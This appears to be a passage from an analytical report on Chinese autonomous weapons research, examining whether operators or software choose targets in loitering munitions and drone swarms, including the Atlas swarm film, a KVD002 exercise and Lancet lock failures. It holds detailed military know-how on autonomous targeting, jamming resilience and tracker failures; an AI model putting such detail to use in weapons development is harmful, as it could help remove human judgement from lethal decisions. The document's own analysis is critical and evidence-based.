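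Chen and colleagues have a good reason for wanting crews to be able to leave. With the common kind of laser guidance, someone must keep a laser beam on the target until the weapon arrives. Few other methods give a person as much control over what is hit, but the beam can reveal the crew's position and draw a counterattack. A seeker that guides itself protects the crew from this risk, whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

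Deep learning could also change the work that staff do before a mission. Many older missiles recognise a target by comparing the seeker's image with a stored picture, or template, that specialists have prepared from reconnaissance. The American JASSM missile carries templates of eight targets, according to Chen and colleagues. They describe preparing templates as laborious and slow, and write that seekers using deep learning can avoid this work. Yu and colleagues also count the templates as a burden.

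A template prepared for one building or ship also records a person's choice of that target. Software trained on thousands of pictures of tanks recognises a kind of object. If an army drops the templates and puts nothing in their place, a missile that used to go after one chosen object will go after any object of the right class. Planners can prevent this by giving the missile exact coordinates, but that works badly against moving targets. Chen and colleagues discuss the switch from templates to trained software only as a saving.

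People on the ground choose the target of Norway's Naval Strike Missile before launch, and no one needs to intervene afterward. According to Yu and colleagues, its planning software drafts a mission from battlefield data and the staff's tactical requirements, and in flight the missile's recognition software only has to distinguish the predetermined target from other objects.

Chen and colleagues expect intelligent munitions to do more, including assessing how threatening targets are and choosing which to attack. They also want several missiles to share what their seekers see, because combining views from different positions and sensors allows better recognition than one missile alone. This could reduce the false alarms that make single-camera recognition unreliable when real targets are scarce. For example, a side view may show that what looked like a tank from the front is a bus. An operator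 could also use the combined picture, but Chen and colleagues describe the missiles sending it to one another.

The same paper recommends producing seekers more cheaply. Factories currently check every seeker against dozens of performance measures, and the engineers think checking a sample would be enough if the manufacturing process is strict. Sampling is ordinary practice for mass-produced goods, but it is riskier when no operator sees the picture, because an operator might notice a defective camera before the weapon attacks.

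### One operator, many munitions

Of the four groups, only Zhang and colleagues write at length about operators, and they do so in two different ways. In a list of technical bottlenecks, under the heading of insufficient intelligence, they write that AI has made notable progress in recognising targets but that its ability to make decisions in complex surroundings is still limited, so in most cases an operator has to step in. They say this "person in the loop" mode restricts the use of large swarms and wastes the advantage of numbers. They want "genuinely" autonomous flight and intelligent decisions instead.

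Their history of loitering munitions follows the same pattern. The first generation, from the 1980s, includes the Harpy, which sent back no live picture and could not be retargeted after launch. The second, from 2000 to 2015, put a person in the loop, with a delay of less than 1.5 seconds. The operator could look around and choose a new target, but the weapon depended on its radio link. The third generation, since 2015, has AI chips and works in swarms. In this account, only the second generation relies on human control during flight.

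Zhang and colleagues claim that third-generation munitions recognise a target, assess the threat and decide to attack in milliseconds, where earlier ones took minutes. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own list of bottlenecks, or with Yu and colleagues' view that the field is still improving individual functions. The list is more believable, because engineers have little to gain from overstating their products' limitations.

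The figures they give also weaken the case for removing the operator of a single munition. They put the full cycle of finding, assessing, striking and checking the damage at under three minutes for the third generation, compared with more than 45 for traditional methods. If an operator looks at the picture for ten seconds and the link adds 1.5, that takes 11.5 of 180 seconds, or about 6% of the cycle. Keeping the operator would therefore preserve nearly all of the time saved.

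An operator has less time for each target when directing many munitions at once. Li and colleagues use 人在回路 only once, in describing a US Army project, Missile Multiple Simultaneous Engagement Technologies. One operator was to direct six loitering munitions against four stationary and two moving targets, and the army then wanted more than 20 munitions in the system. If all the attacks need approval within the same minute, one person has ten seconds for each of six targets and three seconds for each of 20. Zhang and colleagues write that China's CM and Feidao ("flying knife") series can release dozens of munitions at once. With 40, the operator would have 1.5 seconds for each, which is no longer than the delay on the link.

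The complaint about operators and swarms is reasonable. An army could respond by adding operators, spreading the attacks over several minutes or asking one person to approve a group of targets together. According to Li and colleagues, the American project kept the operator and tried to make his job easier. Zhang and colleagues propose depending less on the ground control centre. They write that the "ideal mode" of a loitering munition is to search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack several targets by itself.

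Telling friend from foe in real time is a demanding goal. Software with only those two categories could not label anyone a civilian, and detectors whose only label for people is "soldier" have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues don't mention a third category, but they may be using a common military phrase without meaning to rule one out.

Li and colleagues, who study missiles that fly with drone swarms, do not mention an operator in their own proposals. They define an intelligent missile as one that can "think" better and achieves partial or full autonomy from detection to the final kill. They want groups of missiles to move from attacking like a lone soldier to attacking like a squad.

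They do write that, with a good datalink, an army can control a missile for as far as it can fly, and that the controller may be a command centre in the rear or a command node within the swarm. A command centre has people in it, but a node in the swarm may be another missile or drone, so it could be true that the army controls its missiles all the way to the target even if no person is in contact with any of them. Li and colleagues add that limited bandwidth makes it hard to send high-quality images around the swarm. The same limit would also affect an operator who wanted to see what he was approving.

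However, one term in their paper, 辅助决策 ("decision support"), implies that the software supports a person's decision. They use it when comparing war with the games that AI has mastered. They also concede that they could find no public case of missiles working with a drone swarm, so their proposals are still some way from becoming a weapon.

### An operator in the design

Zhang and colleagues write about operators in a second way in their chapter on key technologies. They say the crew of a loitering munition has to search for, recognise, lock on to and attack targets while also flying the aircraft, and that traditional controls can't cope with this. Better automation should free the operators' hands so that they can spend most of their time and attention on finding and recognising targets. Any intervention by soldiers in a mission should be "simple, safe and reliable".

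This is the clearest argument for a human role in any of the four reviews. It assigns flying to the machine and judgement to the person, as critics of autonomous weapons often recommend. The passage is about a munition that a soldier carries and controls from a hand-held terminal, while the "ideal mode" appears in the discussion of swarms, so the authors may see no conflict between the two. If so, whether a person chooses the target depends more on the number of munitions in the air than on the quality of the software.

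They are vaguer about link loss. If jamming disturbs the datalink, the control system should switch modes so that the munition can still fly safely and keep "a certain ability" to carry out its mission. For a munition that scouts as well as strikes, this could mean taking pictures and returning them later, or completing an attack on a target the operator had already marked. It could also mean choosing a new target. They don't say which of these an engineer implementing the requirement should prefer.

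The operator's absence elsewhere may mean little, because seeker designers have a narrow job, and a paper on cameras and processors need not describe the crew any more than a paper on engines does. A list of future abilities might also omit an approval step because the technology is old, but an approval step that works in heavy jamming would be new. The weapon must send a usable picture over a poor link, wait for an answer and have a set response if none comes. If the Chinese military had told its engineers that every strike needs a person's consent, one would expect at least one of these problems among the six abilities listed by Yu and colleagues. The list instead includes a group that reorganises itself into several independent networks when it loses members, so that the attack can go on.

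### Officers who have to ask first

The engineers worry about munitions that wait for an operator, while some Chinese officers and researchers worry about operators who wait for their superiors. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, has run at least four articles since 30 July on giving frontline commanders more freedom to act.

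The commentary of 30 July called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". A superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate, so dispersed units that receive no orders decide for themselves how to carry out his intent. On 18 October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that rigid command had made forces in recent wars "miss opportunities", because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. Units that already hold authority can also keep fighting if a missile destroys their headquarters.

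On 2 November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute described Ukraine's Delta, a system through which units share targeting data. According to DroneXL, they wrote that troops can strike without asking again if they already have authority and the target is inside their assigned area. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they added. Their article ran on the newspaper's foreign-military page, so here too the most permissive arrangement is described as a foreign army's practice.

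All these proposals move decisions from senior people to junior people, so a human still decides. When an operator approves the target, the machine may send the operator one request, and the operator may then send several more up the chain of command. If a captain may decide alone, those later requests disappear and the weapon strikes sooner with the same software. The captain also probably knows the ground better than a general does. This delegation would weaken the engineers' case against keeping a person in the loop, because much of the delay they want to remove would be gone.

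But the rule Xu and Feng describe, which assigns an area and grants authority in advance, has the same form as the instructions for a munition that hunts in an operator-defined area. The dispersed units described in July, which carry out a superior's intent without orders, resemble the weapons that "understand" intent in Yu and colleagues' third stage. None of the articles DroneXL describes proposes treating a munition as a junior officer, though the engineers' scheme comes close to doing so.

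It is doubtful that the officers will get this freedom. Even Shi and Zhao want strategic and campaign-level operations to remain under central command, and they write that flexibility has "boundaries". A Communist Party committee already supervises the important decisions in a commander's unit, and a political commissar shares responsibility with him. DroneXL reports that American analysts doubt the Party will let officers decide.

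*The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a 2025 study by the German research institute SWP, gives firmer grounds for the same doubt. Chinese doctrine prescribes mission command, but Xi Jinping's concentration of power in his own hands and insistence on strict Party discipline run counter to it. The military has not given up the idea, however. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* describes commanders' own planning within higher-level objectives as critical to the Chinese military's understanding of battlefield execution.

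The Party's distrust of its captains could make it more willing to trust a machine, because much of its concern with officers is about loyalty and a munition has no political ambitions. A headquarters could set the area, target classes and confidence threshold for thousands of munitions and be sure that no captain would reinterpret them. The munitions might hit the wrong vehicles, but authority would stay at the top, and delegating to officers would not keep it there. If approval up the chain remains slow, the easiest way to gain time will be to let the munitions strike without the operator's approval.

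Lim (2026), however, writes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the PLA Daily has for years publicly made a promise that it "may no longer be able to keep". The promise in Lim's title is about commanders, but the engineers' proposals mostly affect operators. A commander who sets the area and target classes before launch is still commanding, even if the munitions then pick every vehicle they hit.

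## The Atlas swarm demonstration of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV released footage of a drone swarm attacking one vehicle in a group of three. The swarm belongs to a system called Atlas, which carries the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Because there were three vehicles, either a person or the software had to choose which one to attack. CASC's film of the FH-901 showed a range with only one tank, so it involved no such choice.

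The fullest public record of the demonstration is *China's drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026), from CCTV+, which supplies CCTV footage to customers outside mainland China. It includes a shot list, a written account and a translated statement by an engineer. Atlas consists of a command vehicle, a support vehicle and a launch truck called Swarm-2, which carries 48 fixed-wing drones. The target was a vehicle standing in for an enemy command vehicle. CCTV+ gives the release date but not the date of the test.

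### What the film contains

The video lasts 79 seconds. Its shots and the written account put the events in different orders.

| Step | Shots in the video | Written account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Swarm-2 truck launches drones, and they fly | Three "visually similar" targets stand in the strike zone |
| 2 | An operator works | Atlas carries out coordinated reconnaissance |
| 3 | Screens show the range and the swarm | Atlas identifies the command vehicle among the targets |
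| 4 | A screen shows the "designated target" | The launcher opens and the drones take off |
| 5 | A drone strikes the target | The drones lock on in the air |
| 6 | More drones fly, followed by an animation | The drones strike the target |

The engineer, Zhang Wei, says over the middle shots, "Our drone swarm has autonomously identified the command vehicle," and adds, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." He then turns to the picture from one drone's camera, says the drone has locked on to the target and is getting closer, and finishes with "Let's see if it can hit it."

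Zhang claims that the machine did the recognising, but he is less clear about the attack, which he describes as something "we" will do next. A person may have been about to order it, or Zhang may have been commenting on a sequence that would continue whatever anyone did. The word "autonomous" doesn't settle this, because it could also describe a drone that homes on a vehicle a soldier has marked. At the end he is in suspense about whether the drone will hit, although picking the right vehicle was the part of the test that an ordinary guided weapon could not have done without help.

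CCTV+ garbles the name of Zhang's institute, but it is probably CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute. If so, he was describing his employer's product.

### Identification before launch or after it

In the written account, Atlas identified the command vehicle before the launcher opened, so a person could have checked the target and decided whether to launch. But if Zhang was right that the swarm identified the vehicle, some drones were already flying by then. The two versions may both be true, since CCTV+ mentions that a commander can send reconnaissance drones first. Those drones could have found the vehicle before the attack drones launched.

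Alternatively, all the drones may have been in the air before the identification, as the order of the shots suggests. Any approval would then have had to reach them by radio. That order is weak evidence, though, because television editors like to open with a launch.

Other outlets worked from CCTV's material, or from the Global Times' report on it, and their wording differed. CCTV+ wrote that Atlas "identified" the vehicle. Defaiya's *China Unveils 96-Unit Autonomous Kill Chain Drone Swarm with 3-Second Launch Speed* (2026) lists "target selection", the function that lawyers argue about, among the things the system combines. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes Atlas as allegedly controlling everything on its own, including the opening of the launcher, and the drones as hitting "those targets", whereas CCTV+ describes a strike on one.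 Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) writes that the system identified "the intended command vehicle", which would imply that someone had already chosen the target.

The four articles give different details but rely on the same source, so they are not separate confirmations. SlashGear points out that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts close to the state, and that nobody has verified it independently.

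### What the film leaves open

Five unknowns bear on who chose the vehicle:

- **Who told the system to look for a command vehicle.** An engineer may have entered that class of target beforehand. Alternatively, the software may have recognised all three vehicles and ranked this one highest, as the Swedish drone did with its armoured engineering vehicle.
- **Whether the operator confirmed the target.** The film includes an operator at work, but CCTV+ doesn't explain what he was doing. Nor does it explain who designated the "designated target".
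- **Whether anyone could stop the attack.** CCTV+ describes drones that adjust their positions in flight, and doesn't mention an operator calling one off.
- **How many trials the engineers ran.** The film shows one success, with no count of attempts.
- **How the targets differed.** Three vehicles can look alike to a television audience and still differ in heat, markings or radio signals. If only the command vehicle was transmitting, a radio receiver could have found it, and the test would have been closer to the work of an anti-radiation drone than to image recognition.

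The film omits so much that it fits all three ways of dividing the choice of target between operator and software. The operator may have marked the vehicle after the software had labelled all three. He may instead have accepted the software's proposal, which is the easiest reading of Zhang's two sentences because they describe identification first and then a strike that "we" carry out. Or the engineers may have set only the strike zone and the class of target, then watched as the software chose the vehicle.

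3DTested's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* describes a CCTV documentary about armed robot dogs that can identify and target by themselves but reportedly still need a person to confirm a strike. The article mentions no such condition for the 96-drone Atlas swarm. This is at most a hint that the swarm needs no confirmation, because the article is careless and could easily have omitted the rule. It converts 9 miles per hour into 154 kilometres per hour, for example. A soldier walking behind a robot dog can also keep in contact with it much more easily than an operator can with distant drones.

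More footage would not resolve a further difficulty, which is that the engineers parked the three vehicles themselves and knew which one was the correct target. On the Dutch chair's reading in Geneva, those vehicles might count as a "specific group", whereas searching a whole district for any command vehicle would make the system a lethal autonomous weapon. The film could accurately record a fairly controlled test and still show software that an army could use under much looser conditions.

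### One success among three targets

A system that picked at random among three vehicles would choose the command vehicle one time in three, so one success is weak evidence of recognition, even if the film shows the demonstration accurately.

| Result of the trials | Probability for a system that guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 trial | 1/3, or 33% |
| 2 in 2 | 1/9, or 11% |
| 3 in 3 | 1/27, or 3.7% |
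| At least 4 in 5 | 11/243, or 4.5% |

Researchers conventionally rule out luck only when chance alone would produce a result at least as good less than 5% of the time. Three successes in a row would meet that standard. If the system failed once, the engineers would need at least four successes in five trials.

The number of unreported trials matters as much. If the software only guessed, with a one-in-three chance of being right, engineers who repeated the test until it worked would have a success to film within three attempts 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³) and within five attempts 87% of the time. Suppose a viewer initially thinks Atlas is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be guessing. If CETC ran a single trial and would have reported either result, a success should raise his belief that Atlas is right 90% of the time from 50% to about 73% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.33)). If CETC could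 repeat the test as often as it liked and would have released only a successful run, the film should barely change his estimate.

CETC's software very likely does better than chance, since published detectors do far better than that on pictures of military vehicles and a company with this much experience could surely build one. But beating chance reveals little about how often the software errs. By the same 5% standard, three successes out of three are compatible with a system that is right only 37% of the time. To show that it is right more than 90% of the time, the engineers would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7% and 0.9²⁸ is slightly more than 5%.

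Those trials would have to vary. If the command vehicle always stood on the left, a drone that flew to the coordinates of the left-hand vehicle would score perfectly without recognising anything. The engineers would have to move the vehicles around, change the light and the direction of approach, and sometimes remove the command vehicle. If it were always present, the software would only have to pick which of three objects looked most like a command vehicle. In war it also has to be able to reject every candidate, because a system that always returns its best match would attack an ambulance if that were the best match in view.

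More vehicles would make the choice harder as well. If each look-alike independently had a 1% chance of scoring higher than the real command vehicle, the software would pick correctly 98% of the time with two look-alikes, as on the range (0.99²), 82% of the time with 20, and only 13% of the time with 200. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent. The software may mistake one van for the command vehicle every time and never mistake a hundred others. The figures still show how a system that rarely failed in the filmed demonstration could fail most of the time in a city.

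### Three seconds for each drone

The Swarm-2 truck releases one drone every three seconds, an interval that CCTV+ says is meant to keep them safely apart. A full load of 48 therefore takes about 2.4 minutes to launch. If the drones attacked at the same interval and one operator had to approve each drone's target as it came up, the operator would have three seconds for each.

CCTV+ reports that one operator can control up to 96 drones, or two truckloads. If both trucks launched at the same time, the operator's time per drone would fall to 1.5 seconds. But several drones may share a target, which the operator would need to approve only once.

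| Drones sent at each target | Targets for 48 drones | Time for each approval | Targets for 96 drones | Time for each approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 3 seconds | 96 | 1.5 seconds |
| 4 | 12 | 12 seconds | 24 | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 6 | 24 seconds | 12 | 12 seconds |
| All | 1 | 144 seconds | 1 | 144 seconds |

The demonstration belongs in the bottom row. It had one target, so the operator could have studied the vehicle for two minutes without delaying the swarm. The system's speed did not prevent a person from choosing the target. In a mass attack on separate vehicles, the top row applies, and approval would amount to pressing a button every second or two.

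The table overstates the time pressure on the operator in some ways. Atlas drones can carry cameras, jamming equipment or radio relays instead of warheads, so a swarm of 96 may contain far fewer than 96 attackers. The drones could also circle while they wait for approval. An earlier report put their endurance at more than an hour, and an operator who spread 96 approvals over an hour would have 37.5 seconds for each. But the last drones in the queue would have almost no flying time left, and the enemy would have had an hour's warning.

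Approval before launch is another way to gain time, and it fits the order of events in CCTV+'s written account. However, the target can move before the drones arrive. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, and a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 6 kilometres in that time. The attack drones must then find it again, and if two similar vehicles are driving beside it, the software has to repeat the choice that the operator thought he had made.

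The claim about one operator may be a simplification. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), an Azerbaijani account based on the Turkish agency Anadolu, includes both the claim that a single operator can control up to 96 drones and a claim from earlier coverage that a single command vehicle can. A command vehicle may have a crew, and four people sharing 96 approvals would have four times as long for each as one operator would.

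According to ZDNet Korea, CCTV compared the operator's job to flying nearly 100 kites at once. The comparison suits formation flying, where the software keeps the drones apart and the person gives a general direction, but it doesn't cover targeting. Gramegna (2026), in *China's Atlas System*, extends the comparison by asking readers to imagine 96 kites on one line and telling them, "You set the intent". That would put Atlas close to the third stage that Yu and colleagues imagined, in which weapons understand the purpose of an operation, but CCTV+ reports no such capability.

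ZDNet Korea reports that Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military commentator, thinks direct human control alone cannot cope with tasks such as recognising targets, dividing up the work and planning routes. This is a good reason to automate route planning, because nobody can steer 96 aircraft. It is a much weaker reason to automate the choice of target, because people can supervise that unless nearly every drone has its own target. The tasks he lists do not include the decision to attack.

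### From truck launcher to 200 drones

CETC had been developing truck-launched swarms for years. In 2020 one of its institutes released video of a military truck launching small drones from a block of tubes. *200 droni capaci di pianificare attacchi multipli in autonomia* (Rienzo, 2026), an article on an Italian technology site, describes two later systems. The Swarm I vehicle, shown at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, launched reconnaissance drones under an operator's control. Swarm-2, shown there in 2024, has drones that can carry sensors, munitions or other equipment, reach 100 km/h and fly for more than an hour. At that speed, a three-second gap leaves 83 metres between drones. CCTV+ calls the drones in the March film "high-speed", which is an overstatement if Rienzo's figure still applies.

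Two months before the Atlas film, CCTV reported that researchers at NUDT, where Xu Yibo's team developed its damage-assessment software, had tested an even larger swarm. One person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched simultaneously from several vehicles. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* relays the broadcast via the South China Morning Post. At 48 drones to a vehicle, 200 drones need at least five vehicles. Each drone can reportedly switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and striking, but NDTV doesn't report whether the operator can order a switch or only the drones can agree on it among themselves.

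DroneXL (2026) doubts that the soldier controls the drones in the ordinary sense. In its view, the soldier sets objectives and monitors the drones' status, while the software handles flight paths, avoids collisions and assigns tasks. The site also infers that the test almost certainly took place in a controlled setting, with good weather and coordinates mapped in advance. That inference is reasonable for a televised test. Coordinates mapped in advance would greatly reduce what the drones had to recognise.

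The broadcast drew most attention for its claim about jamming, which other reports expanded. Xiang Xiaojia, an NUDT researcher, told CCTV that drones under interference could still plan their own flight paths and search an area together. Ekonomim's *Çin'den otonom dron sürüsü gösterisi*, a Turkish report, says the swarm continues to cooperate even when the command link is cut. Rienzo concludes that it can attack several targets without any human intervention. Only Xiang's claim comes from a researcher, and it covers flying and searching, which precede target selection.

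Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, quotes CETC's engineers from a CCTV video about the company's 96-drone swarm. They claim that even "with zero signal", the drones "still know how to complete the mission together" and can operate "entirely on their own without human controls". If the mission includes the strike, this would mean that the swarm can attack after losing contact with its operator. The claim doesn't establish whether it would attack a vehicle that he had never approved, since the drones might be working through a list of targets that he accepted before the link failed.

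The engineers probably use "zero signal" to mean the loss of the link to the ground. CCTV+ says the drones keep formation by communicating and sharing information, so a swarm that acts "together" presumably still has radio contact between its members. Xu and colleagues at NUDT instead assumed that the munitions cannot communicate at all, and had each one judge its target alone.

Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone industry lend some credibility to CETC's. These claims show that many Chinese companies are working on the same problem, but they are also advertising and don't verify CETC's. A fixed-wing swarm that can hold formation without an operator is also a much smaller achievement than one that can be trusted to find its own targets.

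### CETC's own assessment

In September 2026 the institute behind the swarm published an article that was noticeably more modest than the film. According to Liang's (2026) summary in the Global Times, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, the institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together easily impress many people but are not necessarily effective in combat. It also complained of duplicated projects in the industry and too much hype.

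It judged swarms by five abilities: survival, awareness of the surroundings, planning, carrying out missions, and learning.

| Ability | What the institute counts as achieved | What it counts as unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses, jamming and broken communications | Resilience of mixed swarms when the enemy denies them communications |
| Awareness | Several drones combine their views to screen targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Small targets in cluttered surroundings |
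| Planning | Formation changes, routes and division of tasks for large fixed-wing swarms | New tactics against an opponent who reacts |
| Missions | The full sequence from reconnaissance through strike to damage assessment | Work with ground and sea systems and with other services |
| Learning | Improvement through simulated trial and error | Learning by itself during operations |

CETC's admission about small targets in clutter is the most relevant to the March film. Vehicles look smallest during the search, when the swarm has to choose which object to approach. A prepared range with three vehicles in a marked strike zone may contain very little clutter. Huang and colleagues name cluttered backgrounds as one of the main difficulties in recognising ground targets, so CETC's admission is consistent with the academic literature and easier to believe than the achievements in the middle column.

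The institute lists seeing through camouflage as achieved but finding small targets in clutter as unfinished. Both can be true if the drones see through camouflage mainly at close range, but Liang's summary contains no figures for either ability. The institute reports no trial numbers, error rates or outside tests for any of the five abilities. It calls for stronger testing through frequent demonstrations and realistic drills, which suggests that it doesn't consider the existing tests sufficient.

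None of the five abilities concerns the operator, so a swarm could score well on all of them whether a person approved every target or none. The list includes learning as something every effective swarm needs, and the institute calls fully autonomous evolution during operations the "next frontier". A swarm that changed its behaviour in the field would come close to meeting one of China's 2018 criteria for a lethal autonomous weapon, as would the "evolving" seekers that Yu and colleagues want. It would also be harder to test beforehand, and the March film would be even weaker evidence of how it would later behave.

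### Announcements before the Zhuhai air show

Airshow China, the trade fair in Zhuhai where Swarm-2 first appeared, will run from 7 to 13 December 2026. Its organisers expect over 1,100 exhibitors from nearly 50 countries and regions, according to the Guangdong newspaper 南方日报's *第十六届中国航展进入倒计时，近50个国家和地区超1100家企业将参展* (2026). At a press conference in Beijing on 13 October, they announced a zone for unmanned equipment in which 90 companies had registered 40 aircraft, according to the business outlet Yicai's *无人机与反无体系化展演平台将亮相珠海航展* (2026). Live demonstrations of counter-drone equipment will be the zone's main attraction, and several new drone models will fly there.

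State media have also built up interest in particular aircraft. Liang (2026) reports in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* that CCTV filmed two stealth drones at the site, one apparently never seen before. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military commentator, considered whether the new one was a combat escort, a scout or a target for air defence practice, but said its role remained uncertain.

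The announcement most relevant to Atlas comes from a rival state company, CASC, whose drone subsidiary will show an upgraded version of Hongshan, a system for managing many unmanned vehicles at once. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 2024 version demonstrated coordinated swarm flights, and that the new one connects drones, ground vehicles and boats and uses AI to draw up strike plans. The company intends to send commands by satellite and drone datalink from Zhuhai's airport to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 km away. The full combat sequence will be simulated, so visitors will probably not see real strikes.

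Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the Global Times that drones at such a distance need to make their own decisions to compensate for satellite delay. This is clearly right for flying, but the delay is small for approving a target. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite, the highest kind in common use, takes about a quarter of a second each way. Sending a picture to Zhuhai and getting an answer back would therefore delay the attack by about half a second, plus the time the person spent looking. Jamming of the satellite link would be a much better argument for autonomy than its delay.

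The company also lists "traceability" among Hongshan's advantages, next to quick decisions and effective control. In a weapon, that could mean a record of who accepted which target, when, and based on what picture. The March film contains no such record for the Atlas command vehicle. The word could equally mean a log of software versions or flight data, and Liang's report doesn't explain what the system keeps.

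## When the onboard lock fails

Four months after the Atlas film, CCTV showed a strike in which the automatic lock didn't hold. Its documentary *Victory*, aired on 31 July 2026 for the 99th anniversary of the Chinese military, includes an exercise in which an army drone, the KVD002, attacks a small unmanned boat. The KVD002 has a wingspan of about 18 metres, fires missiles and flies home, so it isn't a loitering munition, but its lock does the same job as the one in a small munition. In the film, a soldier describes how the lock failed.

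### A boat among the waves

According to the Global Times, the exercise began when the army detected an "unidentified" unmanned boat off China's south-east coast and ordered a drone unit to scout and strike it. The boat turned so quickly that the operator, Zhao Lichuan, could hardly tell it from the waves on the drone's camera, and the onboard computer failed to lock on reliably. With three minutes left before the strike, Zhao switched to manual control, and a missile hit the boat.

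Kadidal, in *Chinese PLAGF operationalises KVD002 UCAV*, adds that Zhao had one minute to position the drone and keep its flight steady while he locked on by hand. The Global Times writes instead that he guided the missile to the target. The weapon may therefore have homed after a manual lock, or Zhao may have controlled it until impact. In both versions, people had chosen the boat before the computer failed, so the error affected only tracking.

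The "unidentified" boat that the army fired a missile at was a target in a live-fire exercise. The organisers presumably supplied it, so nobody had to work out whose it was.

The story rests on Zhao's account in what the Global Times itself calls a "promotional documentary". The footage shows a missile striking the boat from above, but Kadidal reports that the extent of the damage could not be determined. CCTV had little reason to invent a computer fault in a film promoting the military. The fault does make Zhao look like a hero, though, and Chip.pl's *Chiny pokazały, jak KVD002 atakuje. Rozpoznanie i atak w jednej maszynie* (2026) notes that the film presents the episode as proof of his training. If Zhao had missed, CCTV would probably have left the scene out. The caption to China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), a clip on the military's own website, mentions reconnaissance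 and strike but not the failed lock. How often the lock fails is unknown.

The fault is plausible. Chip.pl points out that waves change shape, sunlight reflects off the water and a small boat partly disappears behind the swell. CETC's institute also lists small targets in cluttered surroundings among the problems it has yet to solve.

### What the operator had

Zhao could recover because he had a working link, some time and the training to use both. The KVD002 has radio and satellite links and is large enough to carry the equipment. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* explains that satellite communication adds too much cost and size for most small drones. Small drones usually depend on a direct or relayed radio link, which terrain or jamming can cut.

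A small munition also leaves its operator much less time. At 100 km/h, the reported speed of the Swarm-2 drones, it covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, less than a third of the minute Zhao had for his manual lock. The KVD002 could probably have circled and tried again because only its missile is expendable. A munition can circle only until its battery or fuel runs out, and it gets a closer look mainly by flying towards its target.

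Training is harder to compare. Zhao serves in a brigade that flies these drones, while an infantryman who carries a munition in a tube may seldom fire a live one. Bode and Watts urged states to publish the level and character of the training loitering munition operators receive, which would help with the comparison.

Jamming cuts the link, and the other two advantages are useless without it. Even a skilled operator whose munition has ten minutes of flight left can't see its video or send it commands. The War Zone writes that the aircraft can circle in the hope of regaining contact or return to a set point, but it can't complete the mission either way. Designers who want the attack to succeed must therefore let the software hold the target without the operator.

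Chip.pl argues that the real danger would have come if Zhao had received no clear notice that the computer had lost the boat, or had not had time to react. A lock can also fail without clear notice, even when the link is working.

### A lock that moved to debris

The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition made by ZALA, has the longest public record of automatic locks in combat. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* describes footage of an October 2023 attack on what was reportedly a rocket launcher. The operator picks the target by keeping it inside a large square. The words "target acquired" appear with a green border, and the crosshair stays on the target until the strike.

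According to the Russian news site www1.ru (2025), ZALA's press service described a newer version of the Lancet as targeting in a "fully automatic mode", then explained that the operator points to the object and the Lancet holds it by itself. The phrase is misleading because, by this account, the operator still chooses the target.

An earlier version of the automatic lock shifted from a vehicle to a pile of debris, according to SOFX, a defence news site that summarises other outlets' reports. SOFX gives no date or place for the incident. DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* (2024), which relays an article in Forbes, also reports evidence that cast doubt on the automatic mode. Neither source gives an error rate.

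Tracking software commonly compares each new frame with earlier ones and follows the patch that looks most like the target. If dust or a wall hides the vehicle for a moment, the best match may be something beside it. The software may then update its stored picture of the target to show that object, so later frames match well even though the lock is on the wrong thing. This is a well-known way for trackers to fail, though it may not be exactly what happened to the Lancet. Zhao could notice the KVD002's computer failure at once, but a drifting lock looks normal on the screen, so the operator has to notice that the crosshair has moved off the target.

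SOFX reports that later Lancets display the names of vehicles, such as the Leopard 2 tank, while earlier ones displayed a general lock notice. The operator can check the name against the picture, and designers could make the weapon drop its lock if the tracked object no longer looks like a Leopard. SOFX takes the names as a sign that the Lancet may select targets without a person, but also reports that scout drones still find the target first.

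*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the same division of work. One Lancet operator said that during the final approach he decides when to switch on a function called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". ZALA has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who discussed footage of one such strike with CSIS doubted that the final approach was automatic, because the flight path looked more like that of a drone steered by a person. Together with Zhao's account, this makes two publicised strikes on fast boats in which a person probably guided the drone at the end.

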